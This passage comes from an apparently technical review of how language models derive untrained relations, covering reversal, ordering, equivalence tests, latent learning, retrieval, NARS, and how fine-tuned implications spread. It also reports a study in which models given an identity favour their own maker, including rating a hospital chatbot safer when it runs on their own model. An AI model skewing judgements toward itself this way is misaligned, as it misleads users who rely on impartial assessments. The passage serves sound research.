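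Letting the models write out their reasoning cut failures by a factor of three to five. Training on combined questions also helped, but mainly for questions with the same number of facts as those in training. Knowing facts and combining them seem to be separate abilities, so a developer who has checked only that a model knows each fact has not established that it can combine them.

None of the tests on frontier models used two new facts from separate documents, yet this case matters most when a developer fine-tunes a model on new names. The best evidence on it still comes from Balesni and colleagues, who found that much weaker models performed at chance.

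### Ordering: a position for every item

Models learn an order much more easily. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the higher-ranked of two images. The seven images had a fixed order, A to G, and training covered only neighbours, such as A and B or B and C. The networks then also ranked pairs they had never seen, such as B and E. They were more accurate when the two images were further apart, as people and animals are in similar experiments.

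This is the opposite of chaining, where every extra step makes the question harder. The difference makes sense if the network gives each item a position on a line. It can then compare any two items by subtraction:

score(A, B) = position of A − position of B,

with a positive score meaning that A ranks higher. Suppose training leads it to place A at 7, B at 6 and so on down to G at 1. These positions fit the six neighbouring pairs, and they also answer the other 15 pairs correctly. To compare A with G, the network does not go through B, C, D, E and F. It needs only the two positions, and a difference of six is easier to detect than a difference of one.

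In chaining, the model has to find the middle item and then use it to find something else, whereas in ordering it combines the pairs during training, as it learns positions that fit all of them at once. A network could instead memorise the answer to each pair, but positions are a simpler solution because each one helps with every pair that contains the item, and training tends to favour solutions with smaller weights.

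The same kind of network behaved differently when it had to learn the order from context. Each example had a new set of images in a new order. The network saw all the neighbouring pairs with their answers and then had to judge one of them again. It learned to do this by finding the matching pair and copying the answer. When Geerts and colleagues tested it on pairs that were not neighbours, it did well only if a pair included the top or bottom image. These pairs are easy because the top image always wins and the bottom image always loses.

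The network copied because of how it was trained, not because it was unable to rank. It learned to rank items when the training questions included pairs that were further apart. It also learned to rank when it was first trained on linear regression, where it had to work out a straight-line rule from examples. That earlier training seems to have led it to place items on a line instead of looking for a match.

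### Rankings with exceptions

Real rankings often have exceptions, as when a weak team regularly beats one strong team. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) works out how a simple network should handle such an exception. In its main example, each of nine items beats the next one down, but item 6 also beats item 4. Since 4 beats 5 and 5 beats 6, these three items form a loop, as in rock, paper, scissors, and no set of positions can represent it.

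Cheng and Lippl prove that the network still learns positions, and adds a memorised correction for the pairs in its training data:

score(j, k) = position of j − position of k + correction for that pair.

For a pair the model has never seen, the correction is zero, so the answer depends only on the positions. Training favours both small positions and small corrections, but these preferences conflict. The table shows the positions that would result from following only one of them, if each ordinary win is worth one point.

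| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest corrections | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Smallest positions | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

In the top row, item 3 correctly ranks above item 7. In the bottom row it ranks below, although neither item is part of the exception. A trained network ends up somewhere between the two rows, so it may make this mistake. The outcome depends partly on how it represents a pair. A network that treats the two items entirely separately can use only their positions, so it cannot learn the exception. One that treats each pair as a single unit can memorise any pair but cannot judge a new one. A network between these extremes can learn the exception and judge new pairs, but the more it relies on memorised pairs, the greater the risk of errors across the exception.

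Cheng and Lippl then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 models, with one to four billion parameters, to predict which of two sports teams or poker hands was more likely to win. When the ranking had no exception, the models ranked unseen pairs successfully. This contrasts sharply with the results on chaining, because these models also learned new relations by fine-tuning and were smaller than any that Balesni and colleagues had tested. When the ranking had an exception, the models still did better than chance on pairs from the same side of it. On pairs from opposite sides, some models did well and others scored below 50%, as the theory predicts. The models also did better when they learned the real poker ranking than when they learned its reverse, so a new order is harder to learn if it conflicts with what the model has already learned.

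### Equivalence with new words

Sameness is harder to test fairly because a model has already learned so much about most words. In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) added new tokens to the vocabularies of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They trained only the vectors (long lists of numbers) that represent the new tokens and left the rest of each model unchanged. They then asked the models yes-or-no questions about three relations: equality, "smaller than" and "is a proper subset of" (one set lying inside a larger one).

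They first trained the vectors only on the premises needed to work out the answers, such as that each item is smaller than the next. Both models scored 0.45 on average over all the relations and properties. Answering "yes" and "no" as often as in the training data would have scored 0.39, and guessing at random would have scored 0.5, so the result is inconclusive. Some of the individual scores are also misleading. Llama got at least 97% of the transitivity questions about "smaller than" right, but the correct answer to all of them was "yes", and so was every answer in its training data. It got only 1% right when the correct answer was "no", as in questions asking if a larger item was smaller than its neighbour.

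Shaki and colleagues then added contrasting examples, including many with the answer "no". Llama's average rose to 0.65 and Mistral's to 0.60, against a baseline of 0.49. These averages also include symmetry and reflexivity questions. Llama's scores for transitivity alone are listed below by distance, the number of trained links between the two items.

| Distance | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
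|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Equal to | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.45 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Proper subset of | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 | – | – | – | – | – |

Performance on ordering improved with the distance between items, as in the small transformers, while transitivity for equality stayed near chance. The new tokens for "smaller than" also formed a pattern like the one Llama uses for the numbers 0 to 99, which suggests that training had placed them on something like a number line. But the contrasting examples included distant pairs in the other direction, such as "item 9 is not smaller than item 1". This made the ordering test easier, because the model had some direct information about distant pairs and did not have to work everything out from neighbours.

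A model could in principle use positions to handle equality too, by putting all equal items in the same place. Equal items formed clear clusters when the training data included the transitive links, but Llama mostly failed when it had to derive those links itself.

Llama did better on symmetry, scoring 0.62 to 0.72 for equality after the contrasting examples, though Mistral scored below 0.5. Shaki and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity of the word "is" causes the reversal curse. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because models also fail to reverse unambiguous relations such as "husband of". A yes-or-no question is also easier than an open one, since it includes both items.

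### Sidman's tests on small networks

In *Examining Reject Relations in Stimulus Equivalence Simulations*, Carrillo, Yazidi and colleagues (2025) gave small networks the matching-to-sample task that psychologists give to people. There were four classes, each with six items (A to F). Each trial offered one sample and three comparisons, so guessing would score one third. The networks were a simple feedforward network, a small GPT and a small BERT. The GPT reads from left to right, as chatbots do, while in the BERT each item can draw on those both before and after it. All three started with no knowledge of language.

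Every network learned the trained links to at least 90% accuracy, but in many conditions the networks chose correctly on the derived links only about a third of the time. This was true of most tests that followed the standard procedure, in which the wrong comparisons for A1 → B1 are B2, B3 or B4. The main exception under that procedure was GPT, which scored 82% on symmetry after many-to-one training. But it scored only 4% on reflexivity and transitivity in the same condition, far below chance, so it had not formed equivalence classes.

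The high scores came almost entirely from a variation in which the wrong comparisons could be any item from another class. To interpret them, Carrillo and colleagues added a program that only memorises which pairs earned a reward and which did not. It cannot derive anything, but it can work by elimination. If it has memorised that C2 and C3 are wrong after A1, it will choose C1 when offered all three, even though it has never seen A1 with C1.

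| Training layout | Learner | Reflexivity | Symmetry | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | BERT | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Chain | Feedforward | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| Chain | GPT | 72% | 96% | 84% |
| Chain | Memorising program | 88% | 95% | 86% |
| Many to one | Feedforward | 84% | 34% | 93% |
| Many to one | Memorising program | 93% | 23% | 100% |

The memorising program did about as well as the networks and had similar weaknesses. In the many-to-one layout, A is never a sample during training, so the program has nothing to eliminate when a symmetry test starts from A. In the one-to-many layout, only A is a sample, and neither the program nor any network reached 70% on any test. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that the networks probably also relied on elimination.

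Their method does avoid a flaw in many earlier simulations, which used the same input unit for an item whether it was the sample or a comparison. Those networks received the same input for A → B and B → A, so a symmetry test only repeated the training. They had the opposite problem to the pigeon's, because their design made an item the same in both roles from the start.

BERT's result may deserve more credit than Carrillo and colleagues give it. In the chain layout, F is never a sample during training, so the memorising program can only guess on reflexivity trials that start from F, which make up about one in six of the reflexivity trials. That would limit BERT to about 89%, but it scored 99%, so it must have learned something beyond a list of rewarded and unrewarded pairs. However, Carrillo and colleagues ran each condition only once, and BERT generally scored below 40% in the other conditions.

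## Relations stated in the prompt compared with relations learned in training

A model that cannot derive a relation from facts it learned in training can often derive it easily when the prompt states those facts. Berglund and colleagues saw this with reversals. Researchers have since tested many more relations in prompts, and have used the same facts to compare learning from the prompt with learning in training.

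### Thousands of problems about nonwords

*Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models* (Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer, 2025) adapts a test that relational frame theorists use with people. A typical problem gives the premises that COR is the same as WUG and that WUG is different from LOM, and the model must answer whether COR is the same as LOM. A program generated 1,364 distinct problems and filled each with ten sets of nonwords, for a total of 13,640. Most types of problem had one to five relevant premises, and some problems also included an irrelevant one. The right answer was "yes" half the time, so guessing would score 50%.

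All four models were instructed to reply only "yes" or "no". The two Llama models therefore had to answer immediately, but the two GPT OSS models are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before replying.

| Relations | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT OSS 20B | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same, different | 71% | 83% | 99% | 100% |
| Same, opposite | 55% | 61% | 91% | 94% |
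| More than, less than | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Before, after | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Contains, is part of | 93% | 99% | 87% | 99% |
| I and you, here and there, now and then | 87% | 92% | 88% | 90% |
| Analogy | 47% | 55% | 83% | 84% |
| Transformation of function | 69% | 82% | 97% | 99% |

Problems with one premise test reversal, and even the Llama models got nearly all of these right for "same", "different" and "opposite". As the number of premises rose, the Llama models' accuracy fell to chance, while the GPT OSS models lost only about ten points. For "more than" and "before", adding premises did not affect any model's accuracy.

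The design of the test explains part of this contrast. If A is more than B and B is less than C, nothing follows about A and C, so every relevant premise in an ordering problem has to point the same way. A model can answer by identifying that direction. "Same" and "opposite" can appear in any combination, so the model has to determine whether the number of opposites is odd or even. The program used every valid combination, and there are 2 with one premise but 32 with five, so long problems make up most of the "same, opposite" set and lower its average.

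The Llama models made more mistakes on "same, opposite" problems when the right answer was "no", which may reflect a bias toward agreeing. An irrelevant premise also lowered their scores. The GPT OSS models had the reverse bias on these problems and were 10 to 15 points more accurate when the answer was "no". Most of the models also had trouble when a question swapped points of view, as in "if I were you and you were me".

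The low analogy scores are harder to interpret. One kind of problem states that A is more than B and B is more than C, then asks if A is to B as B is to C. The Llama models gave the expected "yes" less than a quarter of the time and the GPT OSS models about half the time. But Raemaekers and colleagues point out that "no" is defensible, since A might exceed B by five and B exceed C by twenty.

Shuffling the premises changed most scores by only a few points, so the models were not simply following the premises in order. There are no human scores for these problems, but on a similar 69-problem test, adults scored between 80% and 90% on the first four kinds of relation in the table and about 65% on analogies.

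To test transformation of function, a model might be told that AGU means "yes", BUR is the same as AGU and LOP is the opposite of BUR, and asked whether LOP also means "yes". Other problems gave a nonword a price or a time of day. The GPT OSS models got nearly all of these right. The Llama models made errors only on problems with "same", "different" and "opposite", relations they also had trouble with when there was no function to transform.

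This is a limited test of transformation of function, as Raemaekers and colleagues acknowledge. The "function" is a meaning stated in the prompt and tested by a direct question, so the task is another derivation that ends in an ordinary word. In the experiments on people, the experimenters used a shock or a reward to give an item its function, then watched for the response. Raemaekers and colleagues suggest a closer equivalent for future work, in which the prompt sets up a response to one nonword and the experimenter then presents that nonword's opposite.

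### A preference that follows the prompt

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports an experiment in which the response came from training and only the relation came from the prompt. The researchers gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two names after each. When not told its identity, GPT-4o showed no preference between "GPT" and "Gemini". When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) identified it as ChatGPT, it matched 94% of the words in GPT's favour. When the prompt identified it as Gemini, it did so for only 0.2%.

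Study 4 replaced the models' names with the names of their makers. A follow-up used the prompt "You are Kingo, a large language model trained by Ramp AI." Kingo and Ramp AI are fictional. The table gives the share of words each model matched in favour of its real maker.

| Model and choice | Prompt gave its real identity | Prompt gave the other identity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: OpenAI or Google | 98% | 10% |
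| GPT-4o: OpenAI or Anthropic | 91% | 8% |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI or Ramp AI | 99.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google or OpenAI | 85% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google or Anthropic | 74% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google or Ramp AI | 96% | 20% |

The effect was weaker for the companies' chief executives. When the prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it still preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman, though by less than when the prompt identified it as Gemini. Gemini strongly preferred Pichai whatever the prompt said. The prompts did not mention the executives, so the link between each executive and his company had to come from training, which may also have given the models existing preferences about the executives.

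The preference also affected practical judgements. When the prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, the model rated a hospital chatbot slightly safer if it was powered by GPT than by Gemini (4.77 against 4.61 on a seven-point scale). When the prompt identified GPT-4o as Gemini, the model rated the Gemini version safer (5.12 against 4.57).

The Ramp AI result has the main feature of transfer of function, because the models had no history with the company but responded favourably to it as soon as the prompt linked the company to them. Lehr and colleagues think the response starts from an association between "me" and "good". In support, two models matched pronouns such as "me" with pleasant words even when the prompt gave them no identity. On this account, the association passes from "me" to Kingo and from Kingo to Ramp AI, though "trained by" is a looser relation than sameness.

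The models might instead have favoured Ramp AI because they had just read its name in the prompt, which did not mention OpenAI or Google. Lehr and colleagues tested this explanation for model names with prompts such as "You are not ChatGPT", which did not produce the same preference for GPT. For the companies, a stronger control would put two fictional names in the prompt and link only one of them to the model. The models might also have learned from their training text that chatbots speak well of whoever makes them. They could then apply that rule directly to Ramp AI, without needing a favourable association with "me".

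The study is reasonable evidence that an existing response can transfer to a new item through a relation stated in the prompt. It does not establish that a response would transfer if the model had learned the relation in training.

### The same facts, learned in two ways

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt, then asked it the same questions in both cases. For questions about the invented celebrities from the reversal experiments, the model was almost always right with the documents in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model favored the names it had learned to produce in training, regardless of the description in the question.

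The gap was smaller on other tasks. One set of documents contained pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. The fine-tuned model did somewhat better than chance on these problems, and the model did much better when the statements were in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that simple association is enough to solve some of them, because a model that links troff to glon and glon to yomp may come to link troff to yomp. This shortcut gives wrong answers when "all" becomes "some".

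They also took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the words with invented ones, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". The fine-tuned model got some reversals right here, and other facts in the training data may have helped. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" can also connect eagles with birds through "eagles have wings". The hardest questions were about categories for which the documents gave only the parent category, and having the documents in the prompt hardly helped with these.

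Neural networks do not always generalize better from the prompt than from training. Geerts and colleagues' small networks, for example, ranked new pairs more readily when they had learned the order in training than when it was in the context. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* similarly reports that small transformers trained on artificial data relied more on rules when using information in their weights, and more on resemblance to examples when using information in context. But models pretrained on ordinary language did apply rules to information in context, and larger models did so more. Models therefore seem to learn from text how to use a prompt flexibly.

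### What rats learn in a maze

In experiments that began in the 1920s, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the experimenters later returned them to the maze hungry or thirsty, they went quickly to the food or water they needed. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned something they had no use for at the time.

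Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that language models mostly lack this ability. Training adjusts the weights to do the task at hand, and the model stores information in a form that suits that task. Their account predicts the following answers from a model that has learned "Plato taught Aristotle" in training.

| Question | Sentence also in the prompt | Sentence not in the prompt |
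|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Right | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Usually wrong |

The model has the fact (top right cell) and can reverse it (bottom left cell), but it fails only when a task requires both.

One experiment used codebooks, each of which gave a code for each of 40 symbols. A small transformer learned thousands of codebooks and practised encoding messages with them, but in some codebooks, certain symbols appeared only in the definition, never in a message. After training, the model could recite the definitions. It could also encode messages that used the unpractised symbols when the definition was in the prompt, but it scored close to zero on them without it.

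This is a clearer case than the reversal curse because the definition gives the symbol before its code, as encoding requires. The model fails because it learned to recite each pair as part of a definition but not to use it in a message.

The researchers also trained agents to find 15 of the 20 objects in each simulated maze. The agents had often passed the other five objects but were much worse at finding them on request. They sometimes reached these objects by exploring.

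The account fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that masked training teaches a reversal only if the model sometimes has to restore the missing name. But it is easier to identify "what the task needed" afterwards than in advance. Lampinen and colleagues accept that training can also spread information by association and that models sometimes combine facts from separate documents, but they have no precise rule for when this will happen.

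In the example of the medicine with three names, training on questions about Brelvane requires the model to connect that name with the alcohol warning, but not to use the fact that KT-4471 is the same medicine. On this account, that fact may therefore have no effect on what the model learns about warnings.

### Writing the inferences into the training data

One remedy is to derive the missing statements before training and add them to the data. In the controlled comparison, Lampinen and colleagues used a language model to do this. They gave it one sentence at a time and asked for rewordings and reversals, such as "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax". They also put the whole dataset in the prompt and asked what followed from each document combined with the rest.

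Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset raised accuracy on the invented celebrities to nearly the level reached with the documents in the prompt. It was more accurate than prompting on several other tests, and it even improved answers to reworded questions that involved no reversal.

The added sentences turn a derived relation into a trained one. The model still derives the relation, but in context, while someone prepares the data. This makes the method useful to a developer, but its success is not evidence that training on A → B and B → C produces A → C in the weights.

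This method takes extra computation before training because a model has to read and expand every document. The number of possible inferences also grows quickly with the number of names, and each inference can be worded in many ways. Someone has to choose which inferences to include, and any mistakes the model makes will go into the training data. Questions about categories with only a known parent also remained difficult after this treatment.

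A developer who cares about a disposition may need to do more than add facts. The sentence "KT-4471 is Brelvane" gives the model another chance to connect the names, but it contains no warning. Adding questions about KT-4471 that the model answers with the warning would train the response directly, without relying on transfer, but the developer would have to think of that name first.

### Retrieving the source text

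A second remedy is to put the original document back into the prompt when a question needs it, without changing the training data. Many chatbots already search a collection of documents this way. Lampinen and colleagues compare this retrieval with episodic memory, the memory of particular events, which rats may use in some kinds of latent learning. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for such memories, impairs latent learning in some experiments but not in others.

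In the tests, retrieval solved most of the problem for codebooks and for reversals, which require only one name. It also helped in the mazes, which require a long series of correct moves, but the agents remained much worse at finding unpractised objects than practised ones.

Retrieval worked well only if the model had learned how to use its context. In the main reversal experiment, one training sequence in eight contained both a fact and its reverse, which trained the model to get one from the other. Without such sequences, it answered only about 12% of the reversed questions correctly, even with the right document in its context. The equivalent figure for codebooks was about 6%. This should matter less for large chatbots, which have had plenty of this kind of training from ordinary text.

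The experimenters also gave the model a relevant document, along with some irrelevant ones in most tests. A real system has to find the document itself. If a user asks about KT-4471, a search for that code will find the sentence linking it to ostrimidol, but reaching Brelvane takes a second search. Each search takes time and makes the prompt longer. The model also did worse with more text, so the researchers used only an eighth of their largest dataset in the controlled comparison.

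Even a successful search retrieves only the link between the names. The warning is a trained response, so the model still has to react to "Brelvane" in a retrieved document as it would in a question. Neither set of experiments tested whether it does.

### Reasoning in writing before answering

A model can also put facts into its own context by writing them down. As earlier sections described, this let models chain two new facts that they could not combine otherwise, and it nearly closed GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions. Writing facts down may also explain the GPT OSS models' high scores on long chains of "same" and "opposite", although those models also differ from the Llama models in size, design and training.

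Written reasoning needs no extra training documents and no search, but it makes every answer slower and more expensive. It also depends on recall, so if the model cannot recall the link between KT-4471 and ostrimidol, it may have nothing useful to write down.

Retrieval and written reasoning can also fail because nothing in the prompt suggests that the relation matters. Suppose a user writes, "Put KT-4471 on my packing list for the wine tour." The model can do this without identifying KT-4471, so it may never search for the code or reason about its other names. If the user asked directly which medicine has that code, the same model might look it up and give the warning. An experimenter who asks only the direct question will therefore overestimate how often the disposition appears in ordinary use. Statements added in training have an advantage here because they can affect the answer even when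 the model doesn't look anything up.

### NARS: a system with rules for deriving relations

The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) works differently from a language model. Its designer, Pei Wang, gave it general rules of inference, which it applies to statements in a formal language. For example, given "Tweety is a bird" and "birds are animals", it concludes that Tweety is an animal. The rules contain variables, so they work for any items.

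Each statement has a frequency f, the share of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence c, which rises with the amount of evidence. When several rules could apply, the system uses the one with the highest expectation:

expectation = c × (f − ½) + ½.

A rule that has worked once, with f = 1 and c = 0.15, has an expectation of 0.575. If it keeps working until c reaches 0.9, its expectation rises to 0.95.

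Johansson (2025), in *Modeling arbitrarily applicable relational responding with the non-axiomatic reasoning system*, works out how NARS could transfer a trained response:

1. The system practises matching X1 to Y1 and Y1 to X1, and forms the general rule that such links can be reversed. It learns a rule for chains in a similar way.
2. It learns to match A1 to B1 and B1 to C1. Each rewarded choice also gives it a statement about how the two items are related.
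3. The general rules supply the remaining links, including the one from C1 to B1.
4. It learns to clap when it sees B1, and to wave when it sees B2, which belongs to another set.
5. When C1 appears, its link to B1 leads the system to clap.

A second derivation adds cues for "same" and "opposite". The "opposite" cue swaps clapping and waving, which meets the theory's definition of transformation of function.

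The first step resembles the relational frame theorists' account of children. NARS could learn to reverse links from far fewer examples than Coda-Forno and colleagues gave their next-token models, which never learned to. NARS could do this because its designers gave it variables, which let it apply a rule learned with X1 and Y1 to A1 and B1.

Johansson did these derivations on paper, and they depend on a mechanism that the software did not yet have. Johansson, Hammer and Lofthouse (2025) followed the theory with a computational demonstration of "same" and "opposite" in *Arbitrarily Applicable Same/Opposite Relational Responding with NARS*. The psychologists Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer (2026) built a related system in *A partially hardcoded computational model of arbitrarily applicable relational responding*, and used it to simulate results from a repeat of Steele and Hayes's experiment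 on "same" and "opposite". In all these systems, the designers supplied much of the machinery for deriving relations. Their success is good evidence that such machinery is sufficient, but weak evidence about whether a language model will develop it in training.

NARS also needs its input in a formal language. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) describes a way to translate ordinary sentences into that language and check the result by running it. The benchmark keeps a translated problem only if NARS reaches the expected answer.

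Even with the rules, NARS has to choose which conclusions to draw, because drawing every possible one would soon produce far too many. It gives priority to whatever seems urgent or relevant. Johansson limits it further by letting it form new relations only when it acts on what it has learned. Like a language model with a packing list, NARS could have everything it needs to connect two items and still not connect them.

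## How an implication spreads between items that share a fact

A trained answer can spread from one item to another when a model learns the same fact about both. In an example adapted from Ma and colleagues, a developer fine-tunes a model on three statements: Nina lives in Japan, Nina speaks Japanese, and Omar lives in Japan. If a user then asks what language Omar speaks, the model will probably answer "Japanese", although no training statement connects Omar with any language.

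This has the form of transfer of function in a many-to-one layout. Both names lead to Japan, and training attaches a further response to only one of them:

Nina → Japan, Omar → Japan, and Nina → Japanese.

The response then appears for the other name too, as in the pigeons' acquired equivalence. To work this out when asked, a model would have to go forward from Omar to Japan, backward from Japan to Nina, and forward from Nina to Japanese. Language models are bad at the backward step, so if they succeed, training has probably linked Omar to Japanese more directly.

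"Japanese" is a sensible but uncertain guess about Omar. Other guesses of the same form are much worse. For example, if the training text said that Nina plays the cello, that would be no reason to think Omar does.

### An experiment with 100 invented people

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested whether models treat the two kinds of guess differently. They invented 100 people in five groups of 20. In one dataset, everyone in a group lived in the same city and spoke the same language. The training data gave the city for all 100 people but the language for only four people in each group, a total of 120 facts. They then asked the models which language the other 16 people in each group spoke.

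They built five datasets like this. In the first, the languages matched the cities, so people in Tokyo spoke Japanese. The second gave each city a wrong language from the same list, so people in Tokyo spoke Marathi. The other three paired unrelated facts at random: country of birth with programming language, profession with a disliked colour, and sport with a kind of music.

Huang and colleagues reported the average rank of the correct answer rather than accuracy. They ranked ten candidate answers (the dataset's five facts and five implications) by the probability the model gave them, counting first place as 0. A model that ignored the cities and ranked the five languages in the same order for everyone would average 2 at best. An average below 2 is therefore evidence that the shared fact influenced the answer.

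| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

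The first column is weak evidence that anything spread from person to person, although its scores look the most impressive. The models could already name the language people speak in Tokyo, so they could have answered without training on the four residents. The other columns are a better test, because only the trained members of the group give a model grounds to predict that people born in Brazil program in Assembly. Of the 20 scores in those columns, 17 are below 2 and ten are below 1.

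The scores probably overstate the effect somewhat, because Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and dataset and reported the one with the best test result. The learning rate sets the size of each training adjustment, and the implication's spread was sensitive to it. A score such as OLMo's 1.84 for colours could easily be due to chance, but Gemma's 0.19 for wrong languages could not, especially since training had to override what the model had already learned about the cities.

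Huang and colleagues also ran a larger test, using the names of 500 real people and questions in place of plain statements. They paired ten birthplaces with ten sports at random and trained the models on the sport for half of the people. Ranking the sports in the same order for everyone would give the correct sport an average rank of 4.5 at best, where 0 is the top rank. The models' averages were between 0.68 and 3.30, although Llama's results varied too much between runs to be very informative.

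The same kind of training gave the models a reasonable belief about Omar's language and baseless beliefs about what programmers from Brazil use. Huang and colleagues argue that one process produces both. The experiments alone don't establish this, because the models may have used their existing knowledge for the real languages and a different process for the arbitrary pairs. The argument depends more on their mathematical analysis, which shows how a model could fill in both kinds of answer without distinguishing between them.

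### Two matrices and one forced answer

The analysis uses a one-layer model in which the name and the relation each add a weight to an answer's score. The weights from "speaks" favour languages over countries but are the same for every language, so the choice between Japanese and French depends on the weights from "Omar". Ma and colleagues later used a similar model for husbands and wives.

These weights form a table with a column for each name and a row for each answer. A transformer stores the table indirectly. Its value matrix holds a list of numbers for each name, and its output matrix holds a list of the same length for each answer. To get the weight from a name to an answer, the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products.

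The simplest case has one number in each list. Let n and o be the numbers for Nina and Omar, and let c and l be the numbers for the country, Japan, and the language, Japanese. If the three training statements each require a weight of 1, then

n × c = 1, n × l = 1 and o × c = 1.

The fourth weight, from Omar to Japanese, follows from the other three:

o × l = (o × c) × (n × l) / (n × c) = 1.

The model has learned nothing about which language Omar speaks. But Nina's number fits both Japan and Japanese, so those two answers must have the same number, and anything that fits one also fits the other.

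Longer lists remove this restriction. With two numbers for each name and answer, the model could store the three trained weights and keep the fourth at zero. Whether it does depends on which solution training tends to find.

### Why training prefers the filled-in table

Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Once the model gets every training answer right, gradient descent can still reduce the error by making the right answers more probable, most easily by scaling up the weights. Scaling helps most when a solution separates right answers from wrong ones by a wide margin for the size of its weights, so over a long training run gradient descent tends to move toward such solutions. In effect, this is a search for the smallest weights that separate the answers by a given margin.

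For a model with two matrices, the relevant size is half the sum of the squares of their entries. The nuclear norm of a table is the smallest size at which the two matrices can produce that table. The norm is low when the columns are multiples of one another, because the names can then share a single pattern, and it rises when the table needs more patterns.

For Nina and Omar, the table is

| | Nina | Omar |
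|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | 1 | 1 |
| **Japanese** | 1 | x |

where x is the untrained weight. The nuclear norm of a two-by-two table is the square root of the sum of its squared entries plus twice the absolute value of its determinant. The determinant here is x − 1, so

nuclear norm = √(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|).

The last row below gives the more familiar Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which here is √(3 + x²).

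| Value of x | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 2.24 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Frobenius norm | 1.73 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 2.29 |

The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 1, where Omar's column is identical to Nina's and one pattern covers both. Leaving the entry empty would require a second pattern just to record that Omar differs from Nina, and nothing in the training data supports that. (For x between 0 and 1, this is the same formula as for the married couple in the reversal example, because Ma and colleagues proved that identity statements turn reversal into this task.)

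The calculation does not depend on what the rows mean, so every number would stay the same if "Japanese" were replaced with "dislikes teal". This model performs the same operation whether an inference is sound or baseless.

In a group where p people have the trained implication and q people don't, the weight that Huang and colleagues derive for the untrained people is

x = √(p/q), or 1 if p is greater than q.

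With four trained people and 16 untrained ones, as in the experiment on language models, x is 0.5. With one trained person and 99 untrained ones, it is still about 0.1. In the one-layer model, any positive weight puts the right language ahead of the others, so one example per group would be enough. This may be why the large models needed so few examples.

It also suggests why models can succeed here when they fail to chain two new facts, such as Russ's marriage and his wife's birthplace. Training creates a weight from Omar to Japanese in the one-layer model before a user asks the question, so the model doesn't look up Omar's country and then look for a language that goes with it.

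### Why a single matrix leaves the entry empty

A researcher could also train the whole table directly, as one matrix with a separate number for each pair of name and answer. This model can represent the same tables as the version with two matrices, but gradient descent now tends toward the table with the smallest Frobenius norm, which has x = 0. Each entry adds its own square to the squared norm, so filling in Omar's language does not reduce what any other entry adds.

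Huang and colleagues trained both versions on 80 names in 20 groups of four, giving the implication for one name in each group. Both versions learned the training data perfectly. Only the version with two matrices gave the right implication for the other names, and it did so even when its lists had just four numbers.

They also prove that the version with one matrix can never give the right implication a probability above 1 in 20, the same as guessing, if all its weights start out equal in a certain way. Training on "Omar lives in Japan" lowers the scores of all 20 languages for Omar by the same amount, so the right language is still no more likely than the others.

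Theorists often merge the two matrices to simplify their proofs. This result shows that merging them can be misleading when studying what a model will learn, though it is harmless when studying only what a model can represent.

### Facts the model already knew

In these experiments, the shared fact was new to the model. In ordinary use, most connections between items come from pretraining, and two other studies examined whether new information spreads along those connections.

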